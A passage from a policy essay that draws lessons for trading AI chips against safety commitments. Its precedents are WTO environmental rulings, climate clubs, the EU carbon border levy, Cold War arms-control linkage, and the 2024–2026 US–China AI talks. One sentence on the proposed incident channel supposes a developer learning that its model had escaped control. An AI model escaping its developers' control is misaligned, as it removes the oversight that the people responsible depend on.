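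Section 609 passed the first stage. The Appellate Body held that living species can be exhaustible, citing environmental treaties to show how the meaning of "natural resources" had developed since the 1940s. It found a sufficient connection between the turtles and the United States because they also live in American waters, so it did not have to decide whether Article XX has a territorial limit. It also found that the law was reasonably related to its aim and that American boats faced similar rules.

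The United States lost because of how it had applied the law:

- Officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the American one, whatever their local conditions.
- They refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used the devices.
- The United States negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to do so with the four complainants.
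- Fourteen countries around the Caribbean had three years to comply and more help with the technology, while the others had four months.
- Countries seeking certification had no formal hearing and received no written reasons.

The United States kept the ban but revised its guidelines in 1999 so that exporting countries could qualify with a different programme if it was comparably effective. Malaysia challenged the ban again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before restricting trade. In 2001, the WTO Appellate Body disagreed, finding that serious efforts to negotiate in good faith were enough as long as they continued. Howse, a trade-law scholar, sees the two shrimp–turtle rulings as a fundamental departure from the approach of the tuna–dolphin panels.

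| Issue | 1991 panel | 1994 panel | Appellate Body, 1998 and 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting animals beyond the border | Not allowed | Allowed through control of a country's own citizens and ships | Allowed where the animals also live in the country's waters; general limit left open |
| Making imports depend on another government's policy | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed if the condition is flexible and applied fairly |
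| Negotiating first | Needed to show that a ban is necessary | Did not decide the case | Serious effort needed, but no signed agreement |

A country that required safety tests for foreign AI models could draw on this reasoning. Accepting any testing programme as effective as its own would be legally safer than demanding an identical one. But paragraph (g), which the United States used for turtles, would be hard to apply to AI because no natural resource is involved. The country would probably need paragraph (b), which would require it to show that the restriction was necessary.

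### A treaty that the panel did not apply

The turtle rulings raised hopes that WTO judges would give weight to environmental treaties, but a dispute over genetically modified crops showed how limited that weight could be. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments agreed in 2000, lets a country refuse imports of living modified organisms when the science is uncertain. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets governments set their own level of protection, but generally requires them to base restrictions on a scientific risk assessment.

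The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003 that the EU had stopped approving such crops. The EU asked the panel to take the Cartagena Protocol into account. The panel declined in its 2006 report on the case, known as *EC–Biotech*. Under international law, judges interpreting a treaty must consider other rules that apply "between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean all WTO members, and many of them, including the three complainants, had not joined the Protocol. The panel said it could still consult other treaties as evidence of what a word means, much as the Appellate Body had done in the turtle case, but it did not find the Protocol useful for this.

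The EU lost mainly because it had delayed its approvals without good reason and because several member states had banned crops without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, and no one appealed. Legal scholars have objected that almost no treaty has the same membership as the WTO, so the panel's approach would rarely oblige trade judges to consider outside law. Other panels do not have to follow that approach. Still, a government could not be sure that an AI safety treaty would help it in a dispute with a WTO member that had not joined the treaty.

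### Deterrence without a lawsuit

Cihon and colleagues reported that fear of a clash with WTO rules had kept trade measures out of environmental treaties, an effect critics call regulatory chill. *The Big Chill* (Eckersley 2004) examines the claim that WTO rules affect how governments negotiate and carry out environmental treaties.

An earlier version, *The WTO and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Eckersley, 2003), draws its main evidence from the talks on the Cartagena Protocol. The talks collapsed in February 1999 amid a dispute over how the Protocol would relate to WTO rules, and a UN official told Eckersley that several countries had argued those rules prevented progress. Governments reached agreement the following year, but Eckersley concludes that the trade provisions were weaker than they would have been without the WTO. The final preamble left the dispute unresolved, stating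 both that the Protocol does not change governments' existing rights and obligations and that this does not make it subordinate to other agreements.

The countries citing the WTO also had commercial reasons to oppose strict rules, since they included the United States, Canada and Argentina, all large crop exporters. Without trade rules to cite, they might have blocked the same provisions with other arguments. No government had formally challenged an environmental treaty at the WTO when Eckersley wrote. That could mean that the treaties were safe from challenge or that negotiators had already removed any provisions that might have prompted one.

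*Trade and Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a paper on research methods, discusses how to study this effect when there is no adverse ruling. Successive treaty drafts could show whether negotiators removed a trade measure after lawyers warned of a WTO challenge. The most informative interviews would be with delegates who wanted the measure but gave it up, since they had no reason to use trade law as an excuse. Researchers could also check whether trade measures became rarer after 1995, when WTO rulings became binding, and more common after the 2001 turtle ruling reduced the legal risk. They would need to compare treaties on similar problems, because many environmental treaties have no use for trade measures. For the same reason, Eckersley's figure of only about 20 of some 200 major treaties with trade measures doesn't by itself show that trade law discouraged their use.

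Later treaties count against the strongest version of the claim. The 2013 Minamata Convention restricts mercury trade with non-members. In 2016, governments extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons and banned trade in them with non-members from 2033. Negotiators can still agree on trade restrictions, at least for a specific list of hazardous substances.

Uncertainty about the law may matter more than the law itself. *Towards Coherent Environmental and Economic Governance* argues that this uncertainty can inhibit both new negotiations and the use of existing treaties. The Wilson Center's *The WTO and MEAs* reports the opposite complaint from many business groups, who think negotiators pay too little attention to trade rules. The evidence shows that governments used WTO law to argue against environmental provisions, but it does not establish how often the argument changed the result.

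Negotiators of an AI safety treaty could reduce the same uncertainty by specifying which trade measures members may use against one another. This would offer little protection against complaints from non-members, because the treaty could not remove their WTO rights.

### Climate clubs

The Montreal bans covered the harmful chemicals and products that contained them. Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members would agree on a minimum price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, and would penalise non-members by putting the same percentage tariff on everything imported from them.

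In a simple version of Nordhaus's model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy times the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions. With ten equal countries, each would choose a price 10 per cent of the efficient one. Nordhaus then models 15 regions, each of which joins a club only if it would benefit economically. He calculates what the United States would gain or lose if all the other high-income countries had joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne.

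| Tariff on non-members | US gain from joining, per year | US gain from staying out, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 4 per cent | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion |

Nordhaus tested four carbon prices, each with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a 3 per cent tariff secured all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5 per cent tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not persuade every region to join. With medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff rather than join.

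The results depend on some generous assumptions. One is that non-members do not retaliate, although a large economy facing a new tariff on all its exports almost certainly would. Another is that members profit from the tariffs they impose, which makes the threat easier to carry out. Small tariffs do benefit the countries that impose them in the trade model that Nordhaus uses, but a country that imposes chip export controls loses sales.

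Nordhaus also rules out payments between members because he worries that countries could keep forming new majorities to redivide the money. For example, if three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Instead of paying the poorest countries, he would exempt them. The ozone treaty shows that payments can work when members agree on a narrow purpose for them, in that case covering the extra cost of giving up CFCs.

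A uniform tariff would also conflict with current trade law, because it would penalise goods unrelated to a country's emissions. Nordhaus accepts this and wants governments to amend the law openly, but few have shown any interest in doing so.

### The European carbon border levy

The EU has chosen a narrower measure. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which began to impose costs on 1 January 2026, applies to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price tied to the EU's own carbon market. They can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. In 2025 the EU exempted most companies importing less than 50 tonnes a year, which removes about 90 per cent of importers from the scheme but only about 1 per cent of the emissions.

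The charge starts small because European factories still receive most of their emission permits free. In 2026, an importer can deduct 97.5 per cent of an EU benchmark from a product's emissions, and this deduction falls to zero by 2034. With a benchmark of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product and a carbon price of €80, the charge on goods from a foreign factory that matches the benchmark is €4 per tonne of product in 2026 and €160 in 2034. For a factory that emits 3 tonnes, the charge is €84 and then €240.

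The EU designed the levy with WTO law in mind. The charge depends on the factory's emissions, so a clean producer pays less even if its government has no climate policy. This avoids one of the mistakes the United States made in the turtle case, when it refused shrimp from boats that protected turtles because their country lacked certification. But emissions can be hard to measure, and an importer without verified data must use default values that may overstate them.

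Russia filed a WTO complaint against the levy in May 2025, and India and China have criticised it as a unilateral trade barrier. The United States has sought easier treatment, and the EU promised in a joint statement in August 2025 to work on further flexibility. A special concession to the United States would make the levy harder to defend as non-discriminatory. At the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, governments agreed to hold a series of talks on climate-related trade measures.

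Other countries have responded by pricing carbon themselves, which lets them collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey passed a law in July 2025 to create a carbon market, and Britain plans its own border levy from 2027. The European levy was probably one of several reasons for these steps. The levy gives poorer exporters much less help than the ozone treaty did, because it has no exemption or dedicated fund for the least-developed countries. Nordhaus doubts that such charges do much to persuade countries to join a climate agreement, because the charges don't cover emissions from goods that a country doesn't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

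### Fishing subsidies

In June 2022, WTO members adopted an agreement that bars subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks without measures to rebuild them, and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. It came into force on 15 September 2025, when two-thirds of the members had accepted it. The WTO enforces this environmental obligation directly, as it does patent protection under TRIPS, and no government has to argue for an exception.

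The fisheries subsidies agreement leaves many technical judgements to national governments and regional fisheries bodies. The ban on subsidies for illegal fishing applies once a coastal state, the state where the ship is registered or a regional fisheries body has found a violation. Coastal states and regional bodies also decide which stocks are overfished, so trade panels do not have to assess the stocks themselves. An AI agreement could similarly let national safety institutes decide whether a model had failed a test, and have the trade body deal only with the consequences.

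The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies gives developing countries a two-year grace period for some of its rules within their own waters, and a fund helps them comply. But negotiators took more than twenty years to reach the agreement and left out the subsidies that contribute most to oversized fleets. India, which has pressed for longer exemptions for poorer countries, had not accepted the agreement when it took effect. If members do not adopt broader rules within four years of that date, the agreement ends unless they decide to keep it. The deadline puts pressure on governments to finish the work, but they could lose the limits they already have if they miss it.

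### Which conditions AI could meet

These cases suggest that trade measures support an environmental aim under four conditions: officials can trace the product, they can measure a breach, the rules treat countries with the same conduct alike, and poorer members get help to comply. The Montreal Protocol met all four. Abman and colleagues' finding on deforestation also fits, since satellites can measure forest loss. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

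| | Tracing the product | Measuring a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Feasible, because few companies make them, but smuggling occurs | Feasible for numbers and locations, harder for use |
| AI models | Difficult once anyone can download a copy | Difficult, because a test can be too easy or badly run |
| AI services | Feasible for large providers | Partly feasible, because outsiders can test the service but not models used only inside the company |

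Chips are the part of AI most like CFCs, because they are physical goods that customs officers can inspect. But CFCs were harmful in themselves and had cheap substitutes, while the same chip can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. A ban on trade in chips would therefore cost the countries imposing it much more. Current American export controls also depend heavily on the buyer's country, so they would need to change before they could reward safe conduct as the Montreal Protocol rewarded compliance.

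Models are the hardest case because customs officers cannot stop a file that people copy over the internet, and because a rule about how a developer trained or tested a model governs how it is made, like a rule about fishing nets. A government could more easily restrict the sale of an AI service. The WTO's services agreement has an exception for measures necessary to protect life and health, much like paragraph (b), and a government could follow the turtle rulings by accepting any foreign testing programme that was as effective as its own. It would still have to explain how it compared the two programmes, and experts do not yet agree on how to measure the effectiveness of safety tests. Later sections cover proposals to certify countries' AI rules and the separate exception for national security.

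Governments can choose to treat countries equally and to help poorer ones. A fund could pay for testing laboratories and trained inspectors, or give researchers in poorer countries access to computing power for safety work. The ozone fund suggests that such help should come before penalties have caused resentment for years. But paying a country to stop making CFCs reduced its ability to cause harm, whereas giving it more chips could increase that ability. Funding laboratories and inspectors would avoid most of this problem, though a government that mainly wants chips may value them less.

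## Arms control, trade preferences and human rights since the 1970s

Governments can have trade disputes over shrimp or steel without fearing for their survival, but a bargain over chips and AI safety would involve two military rivals. The closest precedents for such a bargain are the links American and Soviet leaders made between arms control, trade and human rights. In the 1990s, the United States also tried to tie China's trade status to human rights.

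### Arms talks and Soviet conduct

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union had not yet begun talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. His predecessor had agreed to hold them but dropped the plan after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. In *The President's News Conference*, Nixon (1969) said he wanted arms talks "in a way and at a time" that would also help with problems such as the Middle East. He rejected both negotiating on arms regardless of what happened elsewhere and waiting until the two countries had settled their political disputes.

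Nixon linked the issues loosely. He told the Soviet ambassador that February that agreement on one issue did not have to wait for a settlement on others, but that progress in one area was bound to affect the rest, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their meeting. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told him afterwards that the Soviets' interest in a wide range of talks meant "we have the 'linkage'". Kissinger later defended the policy in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*. He feared that without linkage, each aggressive Soviet move would prompt calls to protect the arms talks, which would become a "safety valve for Soviet expansionism".

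The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and in May 1972 produced a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on some offensive missiles. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, use White House recordings to show that Nixon and Kissinger saw the Berlin negotiations and the opening to China as leverage. Their firmest demand, however, was to limit offensive missiles along with missile defences. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit only the defences, and Nixon refused. The two issues were connected in substance, because a country that faces stronger defences has a reason to build more missiles.

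Even without linkage, both governments had reasons to want a deal. Nixon thought Soviet leaders were worried about their economy and about China, and he faced growing opposition at home to military spending. Linkage achieved less on Vietnam, where Nixon hoped the Soviet Union and China would push North Vietnam into a settlement. History News Network reports that both pressed the North Vietnamese, but the pressure was not decisive.

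Jimmy Carter signed a second treaty, SALT II, with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in June 1979. His administration had opposed making the treaty depend on Soviet conduct elsewhere. But Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan that December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty. According to the American Presidency Project's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary* (1980), he still thought ratification would serve American security but considered a debate inappropriate after the invasion. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, said the administration had now "embraced linkage in a lavish way".

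But the treaty was already in trouble. It needed 67 votes if every senator voted, and *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) reported that informal polls before the invasion had pointed to a possible defeat. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on the negotiations also mentions a letter from 19 senators expressing serious concerns. Carter may have been postponing a vote he expected to lose.

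The Senate never voted on SALT II, but both governments said they would keep to its limits. In *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1986) recalled deciding in 1982 not to undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records that he accused the Soviets of violations in 1984 and 1985, and he gave up the policy in 1986. For six years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped ratification, simple reciprocity on missiles preserved at least part of what the treaty was meant to achieve.

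### Trade status and emigration

In 1972, American and Soviet negotiators signed a trade agreement that would give Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, meaning the same tariffs as goods from most other countries. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then proposed denying this status, along with government credits, to communist countries that restricted emigration. Their main concern was Soviet Jews who wanted to leave. The Jackson–Vanik amendment became law in January 1975 as part of the Trade Act of 1974.

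The threat may have worked best before it became law. In 1973, while Congress was still debating the amendment, the Soviet government stopped collecting a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Kissinger wrote to Jackson in October 1974 that he had received Soviet assurances and that emigration would "begin to rise promptly from the 1973 level". Jackson publicised the exchange and named 60,000 visas a year as a benchmark. Soviet leaders denied making any such promise, and in January 1975 they rejected the trade agreement.

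A briefing paper in the Reagan Library gives the following figures for Jewish emigration, with a warning that counts vary.

| Year | Emigrants | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | – |
| 1971 | 14,300 | +13,300 |
| 1972 | 31,300 | +17,000 |
| 1973 | 34,800 | +3,500 |
| 1974 | 20,200 | −14,600 |
| 1975 | 13,209 | −6,991 |

Emigration was 62 per cent lower in 1975 than in 1973. About two-thirds of the fall came in 1974, after the House of Representatives had passed the amendment but before it became law. JTA, a Jewish news agency, describes a dispute over whether Nixon's policy of détente, or relaxed tensions, produced the earlier peak and whether the amendment caused the drop.

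Soviet leaders had another reason to reject the trade agreement. Congress had separately capped new government credits for the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, Moscow had hoped for up to $40 billion. Soviet leaders may have objected less to a public condition than to how little they would gain by meeting it.

Emigration recovered to about 51,000 in 1979, fell below 1,000 in 1986 and reached 213,042 in 1990. The encyclopedia entry credits the amendment with the later peaks, because they came when Moscow wanted trade and other benefits. But these were also periods of better relations or hopes for them, and by 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev was relaxing controls on Soviet citizens in general. The amendment was also in force when emigration fell, so it can't explain the changes by itself.

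### The Helsinki Final Act

On 1 August 1975, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every European country signed the Helsinki Final Act, which covered security, economic cooperation and human rights in one text. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, while Western European governments wanted commitments on human rights, family reunification and the movement of information.

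The Final Act was a political declaration, not a treaty, and it set no penalties for violations. A government that jailed a dissident did not lose the promises other states had made about its borders. But the text gave its ten principles equal standing, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. The signatories also agreed to meet again to review how well they had carried it out.

In May 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to document Soviet breaches of the Final Act. Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Final Act the following January in their manifesto, Charter 77. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that such groups and their Western supporters used the human-rights principles to put lasting pressure on communist governments, which weakened their rule and influenced Gorbachev's reforms.

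Sceptics can point out that Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and had forced his group to disband by 1982. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth attribute the Soviet retreat mainly to economic decline and the rising cost of competing with the West. Communist rule also ended in Albania, which had refused to sign the Final Act. Among the signatories, opposition ranged from a mass movement in Poland to very little in Romania. The Final Act probably helped people who were already prepared to organise, but these differences suggest it could not create an opposition by itself.

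### Untying the package on missiles in Europe

In 1986, linking different kinds of weapons in one negotiation blocked an agreement that both superpowers wanted. Intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) were land-based missiles that could strike targets across Europe. At a summit in Reykjavik that October, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on a formula for removing the longer-range ones from Europe. But Gorbachev insisted on a package that also restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile-defence research programme. Reagan refused to confine SDI research to the laboratory, and the summit ended without a deal.

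The package had helped Gorbachev at home. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, report that the Soviet Defence Ministry accepted deep INF cuts at Reykjavik only because they came with limits on long-range weapons and SDI. The link therefore helped produce the Soviet offer but also prevented Reagan from accepting it. It also caused delay. Soviet records published by the National Security Archive, which obtains declassified documents, show that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms for SDI research within three weeks, but by then the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan.

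In February 1987, a visiting group of prominent Americans told the chief of the Soviet General Staff that progress would be possible only on separate issues. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev then urged him to stop negotiating the issues as a package, mainly because of American politics. Reagan had less than two years left in office, and Yakovlev thought only a major Soviet initiative could produce agreements in that time. He also wanted to offset bad publicity from the resumption of Soviet nuclear tests. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, approved the change on 26 February, and Gorbachev announced it two days later.

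Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty that December. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew.

Untying the package was probably necessary, since Reagan would not give way on SDI, but it was not sufficient. Separate INF talks had run from 1981 to 1983, and the Soviets had walked out. By 1987 Gorbachev was in power, and Savranskaya and Blanton report that his fear of SDI had faded, partly because Soviet scientists doubted that it would work. He also made further concessions, agreeing to very intrusive inspections and to the destruction of 239 Oka missiles, although their tested range of 400 kilometres was below the treaty's minimum of 500. Soviet commanders objected strongly. Gorbachev's determination to reach an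 agreement may thus explain both the untying and the treaty.

Gorbachev also gave up leverage. The INF Treaty put no limits on SDI, and he had hoped to sign a treaty on long-range weapons in 1988 but did not do so until July 1991.

### China's trade status

The Jackson–Vanik amendment also applied to China, so American presidents had to renew China's ordinary trade status every year. After Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, many members of Congress wanted to make renewal depend on human rights. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status*, Congress passed such conditions in 1991 and 1992, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed them and the Senate lacked the votes to override him.

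In May 1993, Bill Clinton renewed China's trade status and set conditions for the next renewal himself. The American Presidency Project's *Executive Order 12850* cites public concern about China's record on human rights, nuclear proliferation and trade. Dui Hua, a human-rights group, says the order required "significant progress" on matters such as releasing political prisoners, allowing foreign broadcasts and opening prisons to outside organisations. The group also notes that an executive order binds a president less than a law does.

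On 26 May 1994, Clinton renewed China's trade status anyway and dropped its link to human rights. China had more trade at stake, since in 1993 it sold the United States more than $31 billion of goods and bought less than $9 billion. But American exporters did not want to lose a fast-growing market, and China's leaders had reason to doubt that Clinton would carry out his threat. Smith recalls in *When Clinton Lost China* that officials in Beijing told him in January 1994 that renewal was certain. Smith was a Republican congressman who supported the conditions, so he had a motive to blame Clinton's lack of resolve rather than the policy.

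Clinton instead argued, in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), that trade and other contacts would do more for human rights than isolating China. His national security adviser, Anthony Lake, said at a briefing published by the American Presidency Project (1994) that the order had brought some progress but could achieve no more. The administration was backing down, so it had an interest in describing the order this way.

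It is unclear whether Clinton intended a strict test. Drawing on newly opened archives, Herwig writes in *The Crisis of Linkage* only that the order "seemed to condition" trade on human rights. If the threat was a bluff, its failure is weak evidence about what a credible threat would have done. The threat still did harm. The Congressional Research Service sees the 1993 decision as a catalyst for the declining importance of China's trade status in American policy. Congress voted to make the status permanent in 2000.

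### Three patterns

Jackson–Vanik and the China order both publicly demanded that a rival change how it treated its own citizens, so a government that complied would have appeared to be obeying the United States. The Soviet case suggests that quiet concessions are easier, since the Soviet government relaxed some restrictions before Jackson publicised his benchmark. If the United States required China to pass an American safety test to receive chips, China could resist for the same reason. An agreement that set the same test for both countries would be easier for China to accept, though American AI companies might object.

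Carter had not threatened in advance to shelve SALT II over an invasion, so shelving it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan could punish Soviet conduct but had little chance of deterring it. If an AI agreement with China needed the Senate's approval, senators could similarly reject it over a crisis in Taiwan, even if neither government had linked the two issues.

The Helsinki Final Act was broad and did not require a strict exchange, so governments with deep disagreements could sign it. People outside government then used it in ways its Soviet signatories had not wanted. A declaration covering AI safety, trade and human rights might likewise give researchers and campaigners something to cite. But any such effect would be slow and would depend on people being free enough to use the text. Communist rule in Europe ended more than a decade after the Final Act, and a similar wait may be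 too long for AI.

The INF package could be split up because the two sides could count and destroy missiles without agreeing about SDI. Officials could similarly set up a channel for reporting AI incidents without settling the dispute over chips. A limit on the size of training runs would be harder to separate from that dispute, because it would need a register of chips. Negotiators who build a package can prepare for its failure by deciding early which parts would still work alone.

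Five cases chosen because they are famous cannot show how often linkage succeeds. Dramatic failures attract historians, and quiet bargains that worked may leave little trace. Even if the five were a random sample and two were judged successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. The cases also overlap, since Jackson fought both the Soviet trade agreement and SALT II, and the decline of détente affected emigration as well as arms control. The five cases can still show how a link may fail or help, and suggest what to check in a new proposal.

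### How far the nuclear analogy goes

McGuire and Mallaby disagree about chip controls, but both appeal to Cold War precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often reject such comparisons because the technologies are so different. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to inspect than a missile. Governments also disagree more about the danger of AI than they did about that of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

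Hatz argues that nuclear history can still be useful because it provides concepts for analysing rivalry, helps identify approaches that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since leaders once took similar ones seriously. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely. But Hatz's review probably makes the analogy look more useful than a broader survey would. It included only works that drew on nuclear history for insights about AI, and excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. The excluded works may have contained some of the strongest objections.

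In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They contrast it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, China might reject a safety deal that left it permanently behind in chips. A deal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would have a better chance, because neither government would have to accept a lasting disadvantage.

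The political lessons of the Cold War probably transfer better than the technical ones. Leaders still dislike yielding to a rival in public, and legislatures still punish foreign governments for unrelated conduct. But while INF inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed and know that it was gone, inspectors who watched engineers delete a dangerous AI model would not know whether other copies remained. Hatz reports that several researchers would therefore concentrate verification on chips. Chips are an imperfect analogue of nuclear material, though, because they emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them.

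Gorbachev and Reagan also controlled the missiles they gave up. When Gorbachev conceded the Oka missile, he overrode his generals by keeping them out of the room. Private companies own most of the advanced AI models and design the AI chips, so an American president would have to make these companies comply with any bargain. The president could not override them as Gorbachev did his generals, because they could challenge new rules in court or lobby Congress to block them.

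## Chips and safety in US–China talks, 2024 to 2026

Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva and during a round of trade talks, and the two countries' presidents discussed them at several meetings. In 2026 the United States loosened its chip controls and then tightened them. Neither government has announced an exchange of chips for safety commitments, but people on every side of the debate over such an exchange cite these meetings as evidence.

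### From Geneva to Beijing

The Geneva talks of May 2024 achieved little. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a group of American experts, but China sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. McGuire takes this as evidence that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to obtain American technology. Singer concludes only that the two sides had expected different conversations. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the approach in Geneva as diplomacy and scientific exchange, which might explain why Beijing sent diplomats.

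When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met later that year, they affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. McGuire calls this sensible but expects nuclear weapons to be "a class of one". He thinks neither government would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

Washington then loosened its chip controls without asking for anything on safety, at least publicly. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as the H200, one of the most powerful AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that from 15 January the department would consider applications case by case. Exporters had to certify that the United States had enough supply, have a third party in the United States test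 the product, and check who would use the chips, including remotely. None of these conditions required China to test its AI models.

Interest in talks revived in April, when the American AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Four days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed there would be a dialogue. The news site Domino Theory reports that he described its purpose much more broadly, as making AI contribute to human progress and the common welfare.

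Citing Reuters, the Fudan scholars wrote that trade negotiators on both sides were now coordinating AI issues. They attributed this to the trade teams' frequent meetings and stable channel. But they also expected the dialogue to lean towards trade and to make progress on "export controls and model governance", a combination of subjects that most American advocates of safety talks wanted to avoid. A separate assessment from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

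### China's terms and the September talks

By July, the two governments were planning AI talks ahead of Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining an advantage after forming AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. The commentators expected further American controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, chips give Washington little leverage, but commentators in the country under pressure have an obvious reason to say that the pressure will fail.

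Yuyuantantian, the account linked to Chinese state television, published its terms on 30 August. It demanded proof that American companies faced the same safety rules and, Bloomberg reported, wanted the two sides to jointly distinguish between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". The United States justifies its chip controls as protection against a security threat. With an equal say in the distinction, China could argue that the controls concern technological competition instead. The terms therefore gave Beijing a way to bring up the controls without making looser ones a condition for talks.

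The two governments were also quarrelling over distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a rival's model. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the accusation groundless. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent still met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

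China's commerce ministry described the event differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes its spokesman as saying the first AI dialogue took place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as would follow-up contacts. The same round covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. The AI talks could therefore lose their forum if the trade talks collapsed, even though neither side had made one conditional on the other.

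At the Washington summit a few days later, the leaders agreed to the incident channel and to another AI discussion by November. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists the other results, including a memorandum on military crisis communications, a two-month extension of the trade truce and a Chinese promise to buy American coal. Trump still said he was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

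Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the incident channel requires the two governments only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. He would give it named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents, so that officials could establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Earlier direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, says the plan doesn't involve the private sector. This is a serious gap, because a developer would often be the first to know that its model had escaped control.

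### Tighter controls and the Shenzhen meeting

The Commerce Department issued its new chip rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. Chinese companies had been getting around the ban on buying the best chips by renting them in other countries. Data centres that serve such companies now need a licence above a certain level of computing power. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) puts this level at 12 million units on the department's scale, equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to five countries, but companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

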